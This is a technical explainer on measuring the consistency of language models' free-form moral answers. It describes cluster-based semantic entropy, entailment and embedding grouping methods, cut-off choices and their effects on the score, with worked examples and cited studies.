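# Scoring the consistency of free-form moral answers with entropy over clusters of meaning

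## Why moral answers are grouped by meaning before entropy is computed

A large language model is a program that writes text one word-piece at a time, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Evaluators can check answers to factual questions against a key, but many moral questions have no key that everyone accepts. Evaluators therefore often test something more modest, which is whether the model's answers are consistent. They ask the identical question several times (resampling), or ask it in several wordings that are meant to have the same meaning (a paraphrase set), and then compute a score for how much the answers agree. Some of these scores are based on entropy, a measure of spread from information theory.

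*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025), a thesis on consistency in language models, pairs a typical question, "Should you tell your friend about their partner's infidelity?", with the paraphrase "Is it right to inform a friend that their romantic partner is cheating?" and treats the two as identical in meaning. They nearly are, but "should you" asks about a duty, while a reader could take "is it right" to ask only about permission. Someone could therefore answer "you don't have to, but it would be right" without contradicting themselves. Small differences in meaning like this one make any score based on a set of paraphrases less precise.

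### Fixed options, and life without them

Early work avoided having to compare free-form answers by giving models fixed answers to choose from. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey of 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was clearly preferable in 687 scenarios ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?"), and neither was in the other 680. They asked about each scenario in six question forms and used a fixed rule to map every reply to one of the two actions. They could then compute the entropy of a model's choices from how often it picked each action. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) later applied the method to models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, with six queries per scenario and an instruction to take a clear stance.

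People who want advice don't usually supply two options, and the format can considerably change a model's answer. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The models sometimes received a list of verdicts to choose from and sometimes only the dilemma. On unedited posts, the verdict implied by the free-form answer differed from the forced-choice verdict in 51 to 55% of cases. Across the whole format experiment, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of that gap may be labelling error, since another language model inferred the verdicts from the free text. But labelling error probably doesn't explain all of it, and a consistency score from forced choices may therefore be a poor guide to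 the advice users actually get.

Free-form answers lack fixed options that are easy to compare, and two paragraphs of moral advice almost never repeat word for word. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the general point that methods based on comparing responses give a perfect score only when the wording is identical.

### From answers to a score

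Shannon entropy takes a set of shares that add up to 1 and returns a single number for how spread out they are. If the answers fall into C groups, and group k holds a share p_k of them, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_C ln p_C).

The entropy H is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when all the answers are in one group and largest when all groups have equal shares.

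The entropy of a set of answers depends on which answers are counted as the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced grouping answers by meaning first, under the name semantic entropy. In its example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Treated as three separate strings, these answers have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which is a much better description of a model that is fairly sure about Paris.

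Kuhn and colleagues weighted each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to the texts in it. Many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a version in which a group's share is the number of answers in it divided by the total number of answers. The literature calls this discrete semantic entropy. A plainer name is "cluster entropy", where a cluster is a group of answers treated as having the same meaning. Both methods were meant to detect when models were making facts up. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) had already used entropy over clusters of meaning to measure consistency, which is its purpose here.

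Dividing cluster entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers gives normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting fabricated answers, normalises entropy this way. The consistency score is one minus normalised entropy, so a score of 1 means all answers fell in one cluster.

In an invented example, ten answers to the infidelity question are all worded differently. Five say to tell the friend, three say to tell only if you are certain, and two say to stay out of it. If each answer counts as its own string, every share is 1/10, the entropy is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, and the score is 0. Ten differently worded versions of "yes, tell them" would also score 0, so the score can't distinguish agreement from disagreement when every answer is worded differently. Grouping the answers by what they recommend gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which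 contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322 to the entropy. The cluster entropy is 1.030 nats, the normalised entropy is 1.030 / 2.303 = 0.45, and the score is 0.55.

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out that the number of clusters alone doesn't show how the answers are divided among them. Ten answers split nine to one form two clusters, as do ten split five to five, but the first split has a consistency score of 0.86 and the second 0.70.

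Published scores can differ because they use different divisors. When an evaluator fixes the categories in advance, the divisor is usually the logarithm of the number of categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 15 samples per dilemma and divided by ln 5 because they had five possible verdicts. Sorting the ten answers above into four fixed stances (for, against, conditional, none) would make the divisor ln 4 = 1.386 and lower the score from 0.55 to 0.26 without changing any of the answers.

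### Three ways to decide that two answers match

A human reader sorted the answers in the example, but at scale a program has to do it. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of tool for this in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty measures. They also warn that a measure of spread over meanings is only as faithful as the tool that compares the texts.

An entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that reads two texts in order and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. These models are usually small and take little compute to run alongside the model under test. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "Tell her, and do it in person" entails "tell her", but "tell her" does not entail telling her in person. The standard method therefore groups two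 answers together only if each entails the other.

An embedding model such as Sentence-BERT turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts on similar topics tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Unlike an entailment label, cosine similarity is a matter of degree, so the evaluator has to pick a cut-off above which two answers count as the same. This cut-off is hard to choose for moral answers, because opposite answers such as "you should tell her" and "you should not tell her" share a topic and nearly all their words.

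The remaining option is to use another language model as a judge, either to decide whether two answers mean the same or to label the stance of each answer separately. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* used Flan-T5-XL to compare answers in pairs and built clusters from the results. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a judge to label their free-form answers one at a time. Unlike an entailment model or an embedding, a judge can follow instructions about what to ignore, but whoever writes those instructions must first decide what "the same" means.

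### The same in what respect?

A moral answer has more parts than a short factual answer like "Paris" or "It's Paris", so two moral answers are more likely to agree in one part and differ in another.

The coarsest way to read the answers is to look only at the verdict, whether to do it or not. Recent models look very steady when read this way. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and every family gave both versions the same two-way verdict in nine or ten of the pairs, though with so few pairs the error bars are wide. People also agree more often on verdicts than on finer categories. When two annotators labelled 100 of the free-form answers in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, they agreed on 66.1% with five categories of blame, and on 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault.

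A finer grouping also separates answers by their conditions. The score of 0.55 above uses this grouping, with "tell" and "tell only if certain" in different clusters. Grouping by verdict alone would mean reassigning the three conditional answers, which would change the score.

Answers with the same verdict can also be split by their reasons. Suppose that, of the five answers that say to tell, three appeal to honesty and two to the friend's health. Splitting them makes four clusters of three, two, three and two, and the score falls to 0.41. Some evidence suggests that reasons vary more than verdicts in practice. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases and, for some of them, picked the principles behind the judgment from a list of ten. Three leading models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, but the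 principles they chose overlapped by only 0.69 for everyday cases and 0.48 for cases about excuses and duties, where 1 would mean identical selections. Among the human annotators, the figures were 88%, 0.42 and 0.27. These figures come from comparing different judges, not one model with itself, and an overlap of sets is a stricter test than a match of labels. Even so, a model with a stable verdict could easily get a much lower score for its reasons.

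The last candidate for grouping answers is the underlying principle, which can push the score the other way. If the three honesty answers form one cluster and the other seven form another because they all rest on "protect your friend from harm", the score rises to 0.73. It rises even though those seven give opposing advice, some concluding that she needs to know and others that the news would do more damage than good. Bonagiri defines moral consistency at this level, as following equivalent rules of thumb in similar situations. A rule of thumb here is a one-sentence moral principle that a model writes to summarise a question and its answer.

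Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, also examine the reasoning behind moral verdicts, but without entropy. They asked three fairly small models to reason within one ethical school at a time, translated the free-form answers into statements of formal logic about what is obligatory or permitted, and checked them in pairs for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst cases. This test doesn't measure whether two answers mean the same thing, because they can give entirely different reasons and still be compatible. The questions within each set also varied slightly in moral tension, so some of the differences between answers may be legitimate.

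Which reading to use depends on the purpose. Someone testing an advice service probably cares most about verdicts and conditions, while someone studying whether a model has anything like stable values will want reasons or principles. It doesn't make sense to report 0.55 without saying which reading it is based on.

### What a low or a high score can come from

A low consistency score may mean that the model is unreliable or that the question is evenly balanced. In the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which is roughly what one would hope for. It is arguable whether a balanced question excuses a model that says "tell" one day and "stay out" the next. An adviser who finds a question evenly balanced can say so every time, and ten such answers would fall into one cluster.

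Scherrer and colleagues partly address the problem of pooling answers across paraphrases by comparing the pooled entropy with the average entropy within each wording. Suppose the pooled answers to two wordings split evenly between "tell" and "stay out", for an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693. If each wording produces an even split, the average entropy within a wording is also 0.693. If one wording always produces "tell" and the other always "stay out", the average is 0. The pooled entropy minus this average measures how much the wording changes the answer. They take high entropy within wordings as a sign that the question is ambiguous to the model, and a large effect of wording as inconsistency.

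A careful "it depends" can also lower the score. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem with biographies. When they regenerated a sentence, the new one often covered a different aspect of the person's life, such as family instead of profession, so the texts differed even though the model was not uncertain about any fact. The same can happen with long moral answers. If a model's view has four conditions and each answer mentions a different two, a strict comparison would split those answers across several clusters.

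A model can score high on consistency and still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues stress that semantic entropy does not detect errors that a model makes every time, and this applies to moral questions too. Answers may even be consistent because they depend too little on the question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated models' moral reasoning on a scale of developmental stages and found almost no variation across six quite different dilemmas, from the trolley problem to stolen food, whereas people's reasoning typically shifts between stages.

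Training can also make a model more consistent while improving little else. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to produce moral arguments that it would itself rate highly. After training, reversing the order of the two options flipped its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the flips to 2.1%, but the share of posts in which the model accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 29.0%.

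## Grouping answers by two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the two-way entailment test for grouping answers, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls strict entailment. The test works well for the short factual answers they had in mind. But moral answers usually come with reasons, and the test separates answers that give the same advice for different reasons.

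### The procedure

1. Sample M answers to one question with random decoding.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster. The entailment model reads the question with the old answer, followed by the question with the new answer, and then reads them in the opposite order.
4. If both results are "entailment", add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster passes, open a new one.
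5. Once every answer has a place, work out each cluster's share and compute the entropy.

The entailment check includes the question with each answer because short answers depend on it for their meaning. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". A bare "yes" to a moral question is also incomplete without the question. A paraphrase set contains several questions, so if each answer keeps its own question's wording, the model may separate a "yes" to "Should you tell your friend?" from a "yes" to "Is it right to inform a friend?" merely because the questions differ. Attaching one standard question to every answer avoids this, but it would reverse the meaning of a "yes" to "Is it acceptable to keep quiet?".

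Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking entailment in both directions takes at most 90 runs of the entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large for this. Farquhar and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models, and for sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5 with a prompt asking whether one answer entails the other.

### Weighting by probability or by count

In the probability-weighted version, the weight p(s | x) of an answer s to question x is the product of the probabilities of its word-pieces. A cluster's probability is the sum over its members:

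p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), for all s in c.

Farquhar and colleagues divide these sums by their total, so that they add up to 1, before computing the entropy. Their discrete version uses counts instead.

Suppose a model produces "Tell her" (probability 0.30), "Yes, tell her" (0.10) and "Stay out of it" (0.10). The first two answers form one cluster with probability 0.40, and the third forms another with probability 0.10. Dividing by their total of 0.50 gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50 nats. Counting the answers in each cluster instead gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.64 nats.

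The weighted version gives long answers too little weight. If each word-piece has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 120 pieces is about a million times less probable than one of 100 pieces, so it would hardly count. Length normalisation fixes this by replacing the product of the piece probabilities with their geometric mean, which is 0.5 for both answers. Farquhar and colleagues use it but concede that it has little theoretical justification. They also found that the discrete version detected errors about as well as the weighted one. Counting answers is probably better for a consistency score. Each user receives one sampled answer, so a cluster's share of the answers estimates the share of users who would get that advice.

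The entropy also depends on the choice of estimator. The formula printed in the 2023 paper averages −ln p(c | x) over the clusters, giving a tiny cluster the same weight as a large one. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 the result is 0.92, although the entropy of two clusters can't exceed ln 2 = 0.69. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the 2023 method for lacking a proper theoretical basis and derives new estimators. LM-Polygraph, a toolkit of uncertainty measures, offers both the 2023 estimator and a newer one as settings, according to its documentation page *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy module*. Two evaluators could therefore use the same software on the same clusters and report different entropies.

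### What the original tests measured

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

The 2023 test used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. They answered about 8,000 trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) and about 8,000 questions on a supplied paragraph (CoQA). Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and checked whether high entropy went with wrong answers. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on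 CoQA, while counting the clusters scored 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the sampled answers formed 3.89 clusters on average for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

The 2024 test covered six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, including biology and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

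These models are now far out of date. More importantly for moral questions, both tests relied on an answer key. They show that the spread of answers over meanings predicts factual error, but a moral question without an accepted answer key has no such error to predict. So good results on trivia don't establish that the method clusters moral answers correctly.

The purpose also affects which temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to sample at. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. Someone testing the consistency of an advice service has no reason to tune the temperature for error detection and should use the setting its users get.

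### When the order of the answers changes the clusters

Logical entailment is transitive: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. The algorithm relies on this when it compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster. An entailment model, however, only estimates entailment, and it may let small differences pass that add up to a large one. Take three answers:

- A: "Tell her."
- B: "You should probably tell her."
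- C: "It might be worth telling her."

A classifier could plausibly judge A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A equivalent to C. If A comes first, B joins its cluster, but C doesn't match A and starts a new one. If B comes first, A and C both match it, and all three form one cluster. The consistency score is 0.42 in the first case and 1 in the second.

An evaluator can instead require a new answer to match every member of a cluster, or draw a graph that links every two matching answers and treat each connected component (a set of answers joined by a chain of links) as a cluster. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses connected components, linking two answers when the entailment probability exceeds a cut-off in both directions. Its purpose is to reward a model for searches that make it more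 confident in the right answer. The table gives the clusters and the score for each rule.

| Rule | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the first member | {A, B}, {C}: 0.42 | {A, B, C}: 1 | {B, C}, {A}: 0.42 |
| Match every member | {A, B}, {C}: 0.42 | {A, B}, {C}: 0.42 | {B, C}, {A}: 0.42 |
| Connected components | {A, B, C}: 1 | {A, B, C}: 1 | {A, B, C}: 1 |

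Matching every member stabilises the score in this example, but whether B is grouped with A or C still depends on the order. Connected components don't depend on the order, but a long enough chain of small steps can join "tell her today" to "it's really up to you", which would be over-merging (putting answers with different stances in one cluster). They also require comparing every pair.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their clusters may depend on the order of comparison, but they report that the order made no noticeable difference because equivalence between their answers was usually clear cut. Advice comes in many degrees of firmness, so chains like the one above are probably more common among moral answers. Shuffling the answers and clustering them again a few times is a quick way to check how much the score changes.

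### Looser rules

Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule for some of their tests because DeBERTa was missing some true matches. They counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, which they call "non-defeating" entailment. Under this rule, "Tell her, and do it in person" can join the same cluster as "Tell her".

This helps with extra detail, but it also groups "Tell her" with "Tell her if you are certain", since advice to tell her in any case includes the case where you are certain. That is a problem for anyone who wants to separate conditional from unconditional advice.

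The looser relation also isn't transitive, even with a perfect classifier. "Tell her, because friends should be honest" and "Tell her, because her health is at risk" both entail "Tell her", but neither entails the other. If "Tell her" comes first, the other two answers join its cluster and the score is 1. If the honesty answer comes first, "Tell her" joins its cluster but the health answer forms its own, and the score is 0.42.

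A still looser rule would group any two answers that don't contradict each other. It would put "Tell her" in the same cluster as "Think about what you would want in her place", which gives no verdict. Strict entailment has the opposite fault, because it puts a merely different answer in a separate cluster, just as it does a contradictory one.

### Same advice, different reasons

The honesty answer and the health answer are a typical pair of moral answers, and strict entailment separates them. The classifier is correct to do so, because a reader can accept that friends should be honest without believing that anyone's health is at risk. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the advice is consistent, this is over-splitting, because it puts answers with the same stance in different clusters.

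The effect on the score can be large. Suppose ten answers all say to tell her, and each gives two of the same four reasons (honesty, her health, her right to decide for herself, and what you would want in her place). There are six possible pairs, and the ten answers might divide over them as two, two, two, two, one and one. The entropy is then 1.75 nats and the score is 0.24. The ten answers in the earlier example split five, three and two over different advice and scored 0.55, so the model that gives the same advice every time gets a much lower consistency score than the one that changes its advice.

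Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three factual examples of pairs that fail the two-way test with DeBERTa:

- Two answers say that mitochondria supply energy to cells, but one adds "in the body".
- Two answers say that heated ice melts and later boils, but they mention the steps in a different order.
- Two answers say that mammals are warm-blooded and have hair, but one adds "like humans and dogs".

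They conclude that the strict rule overestimates uncertainty. The ice pair looks like a clear misjudgement by the classifier. The mammal pair is less clear. One answer has "hair or fur" and the other only "hair", so a strict reader could also refuse to call them equivalent. Moral advice has similar cases. "Tell her, in private, this week" adds detail to "tell her". "Talk to him first, then tell her" and "Before you tell her, talk to him" are the same advice in different words, and a classifier that separates them is wrong. However, "Tell her first, then talk to him" is different advice, so a comparison can't simply ignore order.

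Three chosen examples don't show how often this happens. Grewal and colleagues also compared semantic entropy with a score based on the average similarity of embeddings, using three models and three sets of questions. Their score did as well or better in every case. On one set, with Llama 3.1 8B, it labelled 78% of the correct answers reliable, against 65% for semantic entropy. It also labelled more of the wrong answers reliable, 26% against 17%. These results are what one would expect if strict entailment splits answers into too many clusters. But the two scores also differ in how they combine the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that entailment causes the whole gap.

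Entailment can separate answers over differences that matter only in some settings. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the method put them in separate clusters and assigned high uncertainty, although the exact day was probably irrelevant to whoever asked. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that equivalence is harder to apply to passages that make many claims and agree only in part. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that the method becomes less effective even on longer single sentences, because it ignores how far apart the clusters are and how much the answers within each one vary. In the example of ten answers that all say to tell her, the method treats two clusters that share one reason as no more alike than two that share none.

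### Comparing only the verdict sentence

The obvious fix is to compare only the sentence that gives the advice. The ten answers with different reasons then all become some version of "tell her", so they form one cluster and score 1.

Farquhar and colleagues did something similar for GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. A language model listed the factual claims in each biography, 150 in total, and wrote questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times in as few words as possible, and the researchers computed entropy over those short answers and the original claim. The researchers agreed with every list of claims. Most of the errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim. For moral answers the question would be easier to write, since it is nearly always "What should the person do?"

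An evaluator can get a verdict sentence by asking the model to end with a one-sentence recommendation, but this changes the task, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison of forced and free verdicts suggests that it may also change the advice. Alternatively, a second model can extract the sentence from an unrestricted answer, but it needs a rule for answers that give no verdict, such as an answer that sets out both sides and ends with "only you can decide".

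Extraction also loses conditions that stand outside the chosen sentence. In the ten answers that split five, three and two, the three conditional ones might read "Tell her. But wait until you are certain." If the extractor keeps only "Tell her", the split becomes eight to two and the score rises from 0.55 to 0.78. The higher score is wrong, because those three answers give different advice to anyone who isn't certain. An extractor that keeps conditions avoids this, but the grouping then depends on whether the entailment model treats "once you are certain" and "if you have proof" as the same condition.

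The score no longer reflects the reasons behind a recommendation. That is the aim for someone who only wants to know whether users get the same recommendation. But a model gets a perfect score even if it tells one user to speak up out of honesty and another to speak up because the partner deserves to be punished.

### Does the comparison fit what the score is meant to measure?

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide every method of this kind into an operator, which compares two answers, and an aggregator, which combines the comparisons into one number. Researchers have mostly worked on the aggregator and borrowed the operator from models built for other tasks. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers should focus on the operator instead, because an entailment model tests whether one text follows from another, while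 the user wants to know whether both texts give the same answer to the question.

One demonstration of the problem paired the shortest correct answer to each of 1,000 questions with the longest. In one pair, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one is a full sentence that also gives the publication date. The entailment model gave these pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29 across the two directions. The shorter answer does not entail the extra detail in the longer one, so entailment fails in that direction, just as it does when one moral answer includes an extra reason.

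Their replacement is an encoder that takes the question and an answer as input and produces a vector. They trained it on triplets of two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question, so that it learned to place the correct answers close together and the incorrect one farther away. It gave the short and long correct answers a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for pairs that differed only in the key fact.

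Hoche and colleagues put the encoder into seven existing uncertainty measures and tested each on 18 combinations of models and question sets. Results improved in 120 of the 126 cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and that of the discrete version from 0.612 to 0.724. The initial 0.610 is far below the 0.790 of the 2024 test. The models, questions and entailment model all differed, but answer length may also explain part of the gap, since Farquhar and colleagues had asked for one brief sentence and Hoche and colleagues set no limit. On one set of everyday factual questions, semantic entropy with the standard entailment model had an average AUROC of 0.488, no better than chance.

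The criticism of entailment applies at least as strongly to moral answers, since they are longer and contain more content that can block entailment. The training method is harder to transfer because it assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, and moral questions have no answer key to identify the correct ones. If an evaluator marked every defensible answer as correct, "tell her" and "stay out of it" would both qualify, and the encoder would learn to place opposite advice together.

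Hoche and colleagues use correctness only as a proxy for sameness, though, and point out that their encoder learns which answers agree, whether or not they are true. In their example, two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France get a similarity of 0.980, and two naming Paris get 0.975. So stance labels could in principle replace correctness labels, using two answers that give the same advice and one that gives the opposite.

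Finding opposing answers may be difficult. Hoche and colleagues could use only the questions that their model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, which left 1,720 of 3,160. Taking the wrong answers from other questions instead lowered the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.705. Recent models rarely reverse their verdict on a moral question, so an evaluator would probably have to prompt for the opposing answers, which might not resemble natural ones.

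Someone would also have to decide how to label conditional advice. Paris and Madrid exclude each other as answers, but "tell her" and "tell her if you are certain" agree only in some circumstances. The encoder will reproduce that labeling choice in every score.

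## Grouping answers by embedding similarity, and how the cut-off changes the score

An entailment model has to process answers in pairs, while an embedding model processes each answer once, and the results can be compared with simple arithmetic. Hoche and colleagues needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to compare 20 answers to a question using an entailment model, and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds using an embedding model. But the evaluator also has to choose a cut-off for cosine similarity, and that choice can determine which of two models looks more consistent.

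### From vectors to clusters

The evaluator can encode each answer alone or together with its question. Including the question helps somewhat. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder on answers alone, its average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742. But the shared question also makes the texts more alike. If the question is a 300-word dilemma and each answer is two sentences long, most of every text is identical, and the similarities will probably all be close to 1. A cut-off chosen for answers encoded alone could then put every answer in one cluster.

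*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) encodes each answer together with the question and uses a fixed cut-off. Each answer starts as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, a rule called average linkage, and stops when no two clusters are within a cosine distance of 0.05 (a similarity of 0.95). In the paper's example, a question about the third planet from the sun gets six answers, which give Earth, Saturn or Mars. Average linkage sorts them into these three groups and correctly puts "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" with the Saturn answers, while two-way entailment makes five clusters.

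Before computing entropy, they multiply each cluster's share of the answers by the average similarity within the cluster. This can give a lower value than plain entropy, although they argue that it never can. For example, three clusters of two answers each have a plain entropy of 1.099 nats. The adjusted value is 1.094 if the average similarity in each cluster is 0.96, and 1.019 if it is 0.70. The looser clusters therefore look more consistent, when they should look less so.

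DBSCAN, a density-based method, needs a radius, which is still a cut-off, and a minimum number of neighbours. It links answers that have enough neighbours within the radius, adds any other answers within reach of these, and labels the rest as noise. If nine answers are versions of "tell her" and one is "stay out of it", DBSCAN may label the last one as noise. Dropping it before computing the entropy raises the score from 0.86 to 1, so an evaluator should count each noise answer as its own cluster. Abdaljalil and colleagues compared the methods on trivia questions and got an AUROC of 0.814 with average linkage, 0.796 with DBSCAN and 0.726 with OPTICS, a related density method.

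A program can also set the cut-off from the data. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) describes a system that finds related terms in technical vocabularies and keeps pairs above the 90th percentile of similarity within each group. A fixed cut-off of 0.97 produced 30% fewer candidate pairs, and they were no more accurate.

That works for finding the best candidates, but applying it to each question separately would ruin a consistency score. With ten answers, only about five of the 45 pairs can lie above the 90th percentile. Five links leave at least five connected components, so the score can't exceed 0.47 even if all ten answers give the same advice. Computing one percentile over the pooled answers to many questions from all the models under test avoids this particular problem.

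### Embedding Semantic Entropy

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, replace the entailment step with a more elaborate clustering method. They put the question in front of each answer, clean up the text, and encode it with SimCSE, which is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They then scale every vector to length 1, so that d² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, where d is the ordinary distance between two vectors.

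The clustering method is K-medoids. For a given number of clusters K, it picks K of the actual answers as representatives (medoids) and assigns every other answer to the nearest one, choosing the medoids to keep these distances small. A reader can then look at the medoid to see what a cluster is about. For ten answers, the program tries values of K from 2 upwards and chooses among them as follows:

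1. It rejects a clustering if the average distance from the answers in any cluster to their medoid exceeds a limit τ.
2. It scores the others with the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when clusters are tight and far apart. For each cluster, the index takes the worst ratio of two clusters' combined spread to the distance between them, and then averages these ratios.
3. It stops adding clusters when the latest improvement in the index, divided by the one before, falls below a second setting, γ. If that never happens, it takes the clustering with the lowest index.

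The entropy is the probability-weighted kind, with no correction for length, so counting answers would be safer for paragraphs of moral advice.

Raveendran and colleagues tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on five sets of questions: trivia, reading comprehension, search queries, arithmetic and biomedicine. They sampled ten answers per question and asked for the briefest possible answers. Their method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and beat ordinary semantic entropy in 16. But the margins are small. The average AUROC is 0.791 for their method and 0.786 for semantic entropy, while the reported uncertainty in a single combination is about 0.02 to 0.04. The results support the claim that embeddings can replace entailment for short factual answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but they are much weaker evidence that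 embeddings are better.

For each model and question set, Raveendran and colleagues searched 450 combinations of τ and γ for the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The average τ ranged from 0.11 for Falcon to 0.23 for the chat version of LLaMA 2. These limits are strict, since answers at those distances from their medoid would have cosine similarities of about 0.99 and 0.97. On the biomedical questions alone, the chosen γ ranged from 0.01 to 0.42 depending on the model. This wide spread suggests that γ depends heavily on the model or that the search was partly fitting noise. An evaluator of moral answers couldn't repeat the search without a key showing which answers are right.

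A more basic problem with using the method as a consistency score is that K starts at 2, so the program always makes at least two clusters unless the embeddings are practically identical. Ten differently worded versions of "tell her" would therefore score at most 0.86 by count, and only 0.70 if the program split them evenly. This does little harm in error detection, where only the order of the scores matters. An evaluator who cares about the absolute score could first check whether all the answers lie close enough to a single medoid, and keep one cluster if they do.

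### Opposite advice in similar words

"You should tell her" and "you should not tell her" differ only by the word "not", and a good deal of evidence suggests that embeddings give negation too little weight. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reported that every model tested rated sentences and their negations as more similar, on average, than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. That sample was small, but Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found much the same with newer encoders and more data.

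Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated as near-paraphrases and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then used ten encoders to test whether the paraphrase or the negation was closer to the original. The paraphrase was closer in 71 to 84% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. An encoder called bge-base gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.88 to its paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and 0.96 to its own negation. In this example, any cut-off low enough to group the original with its paraphrase also groups it with its negation.

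A negation can be even harder to detect from embedding similarity when the text is long. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grant funding that differ only in using "may" or "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Moral answers often run to several paragraphs but state the verdict in a single clause.

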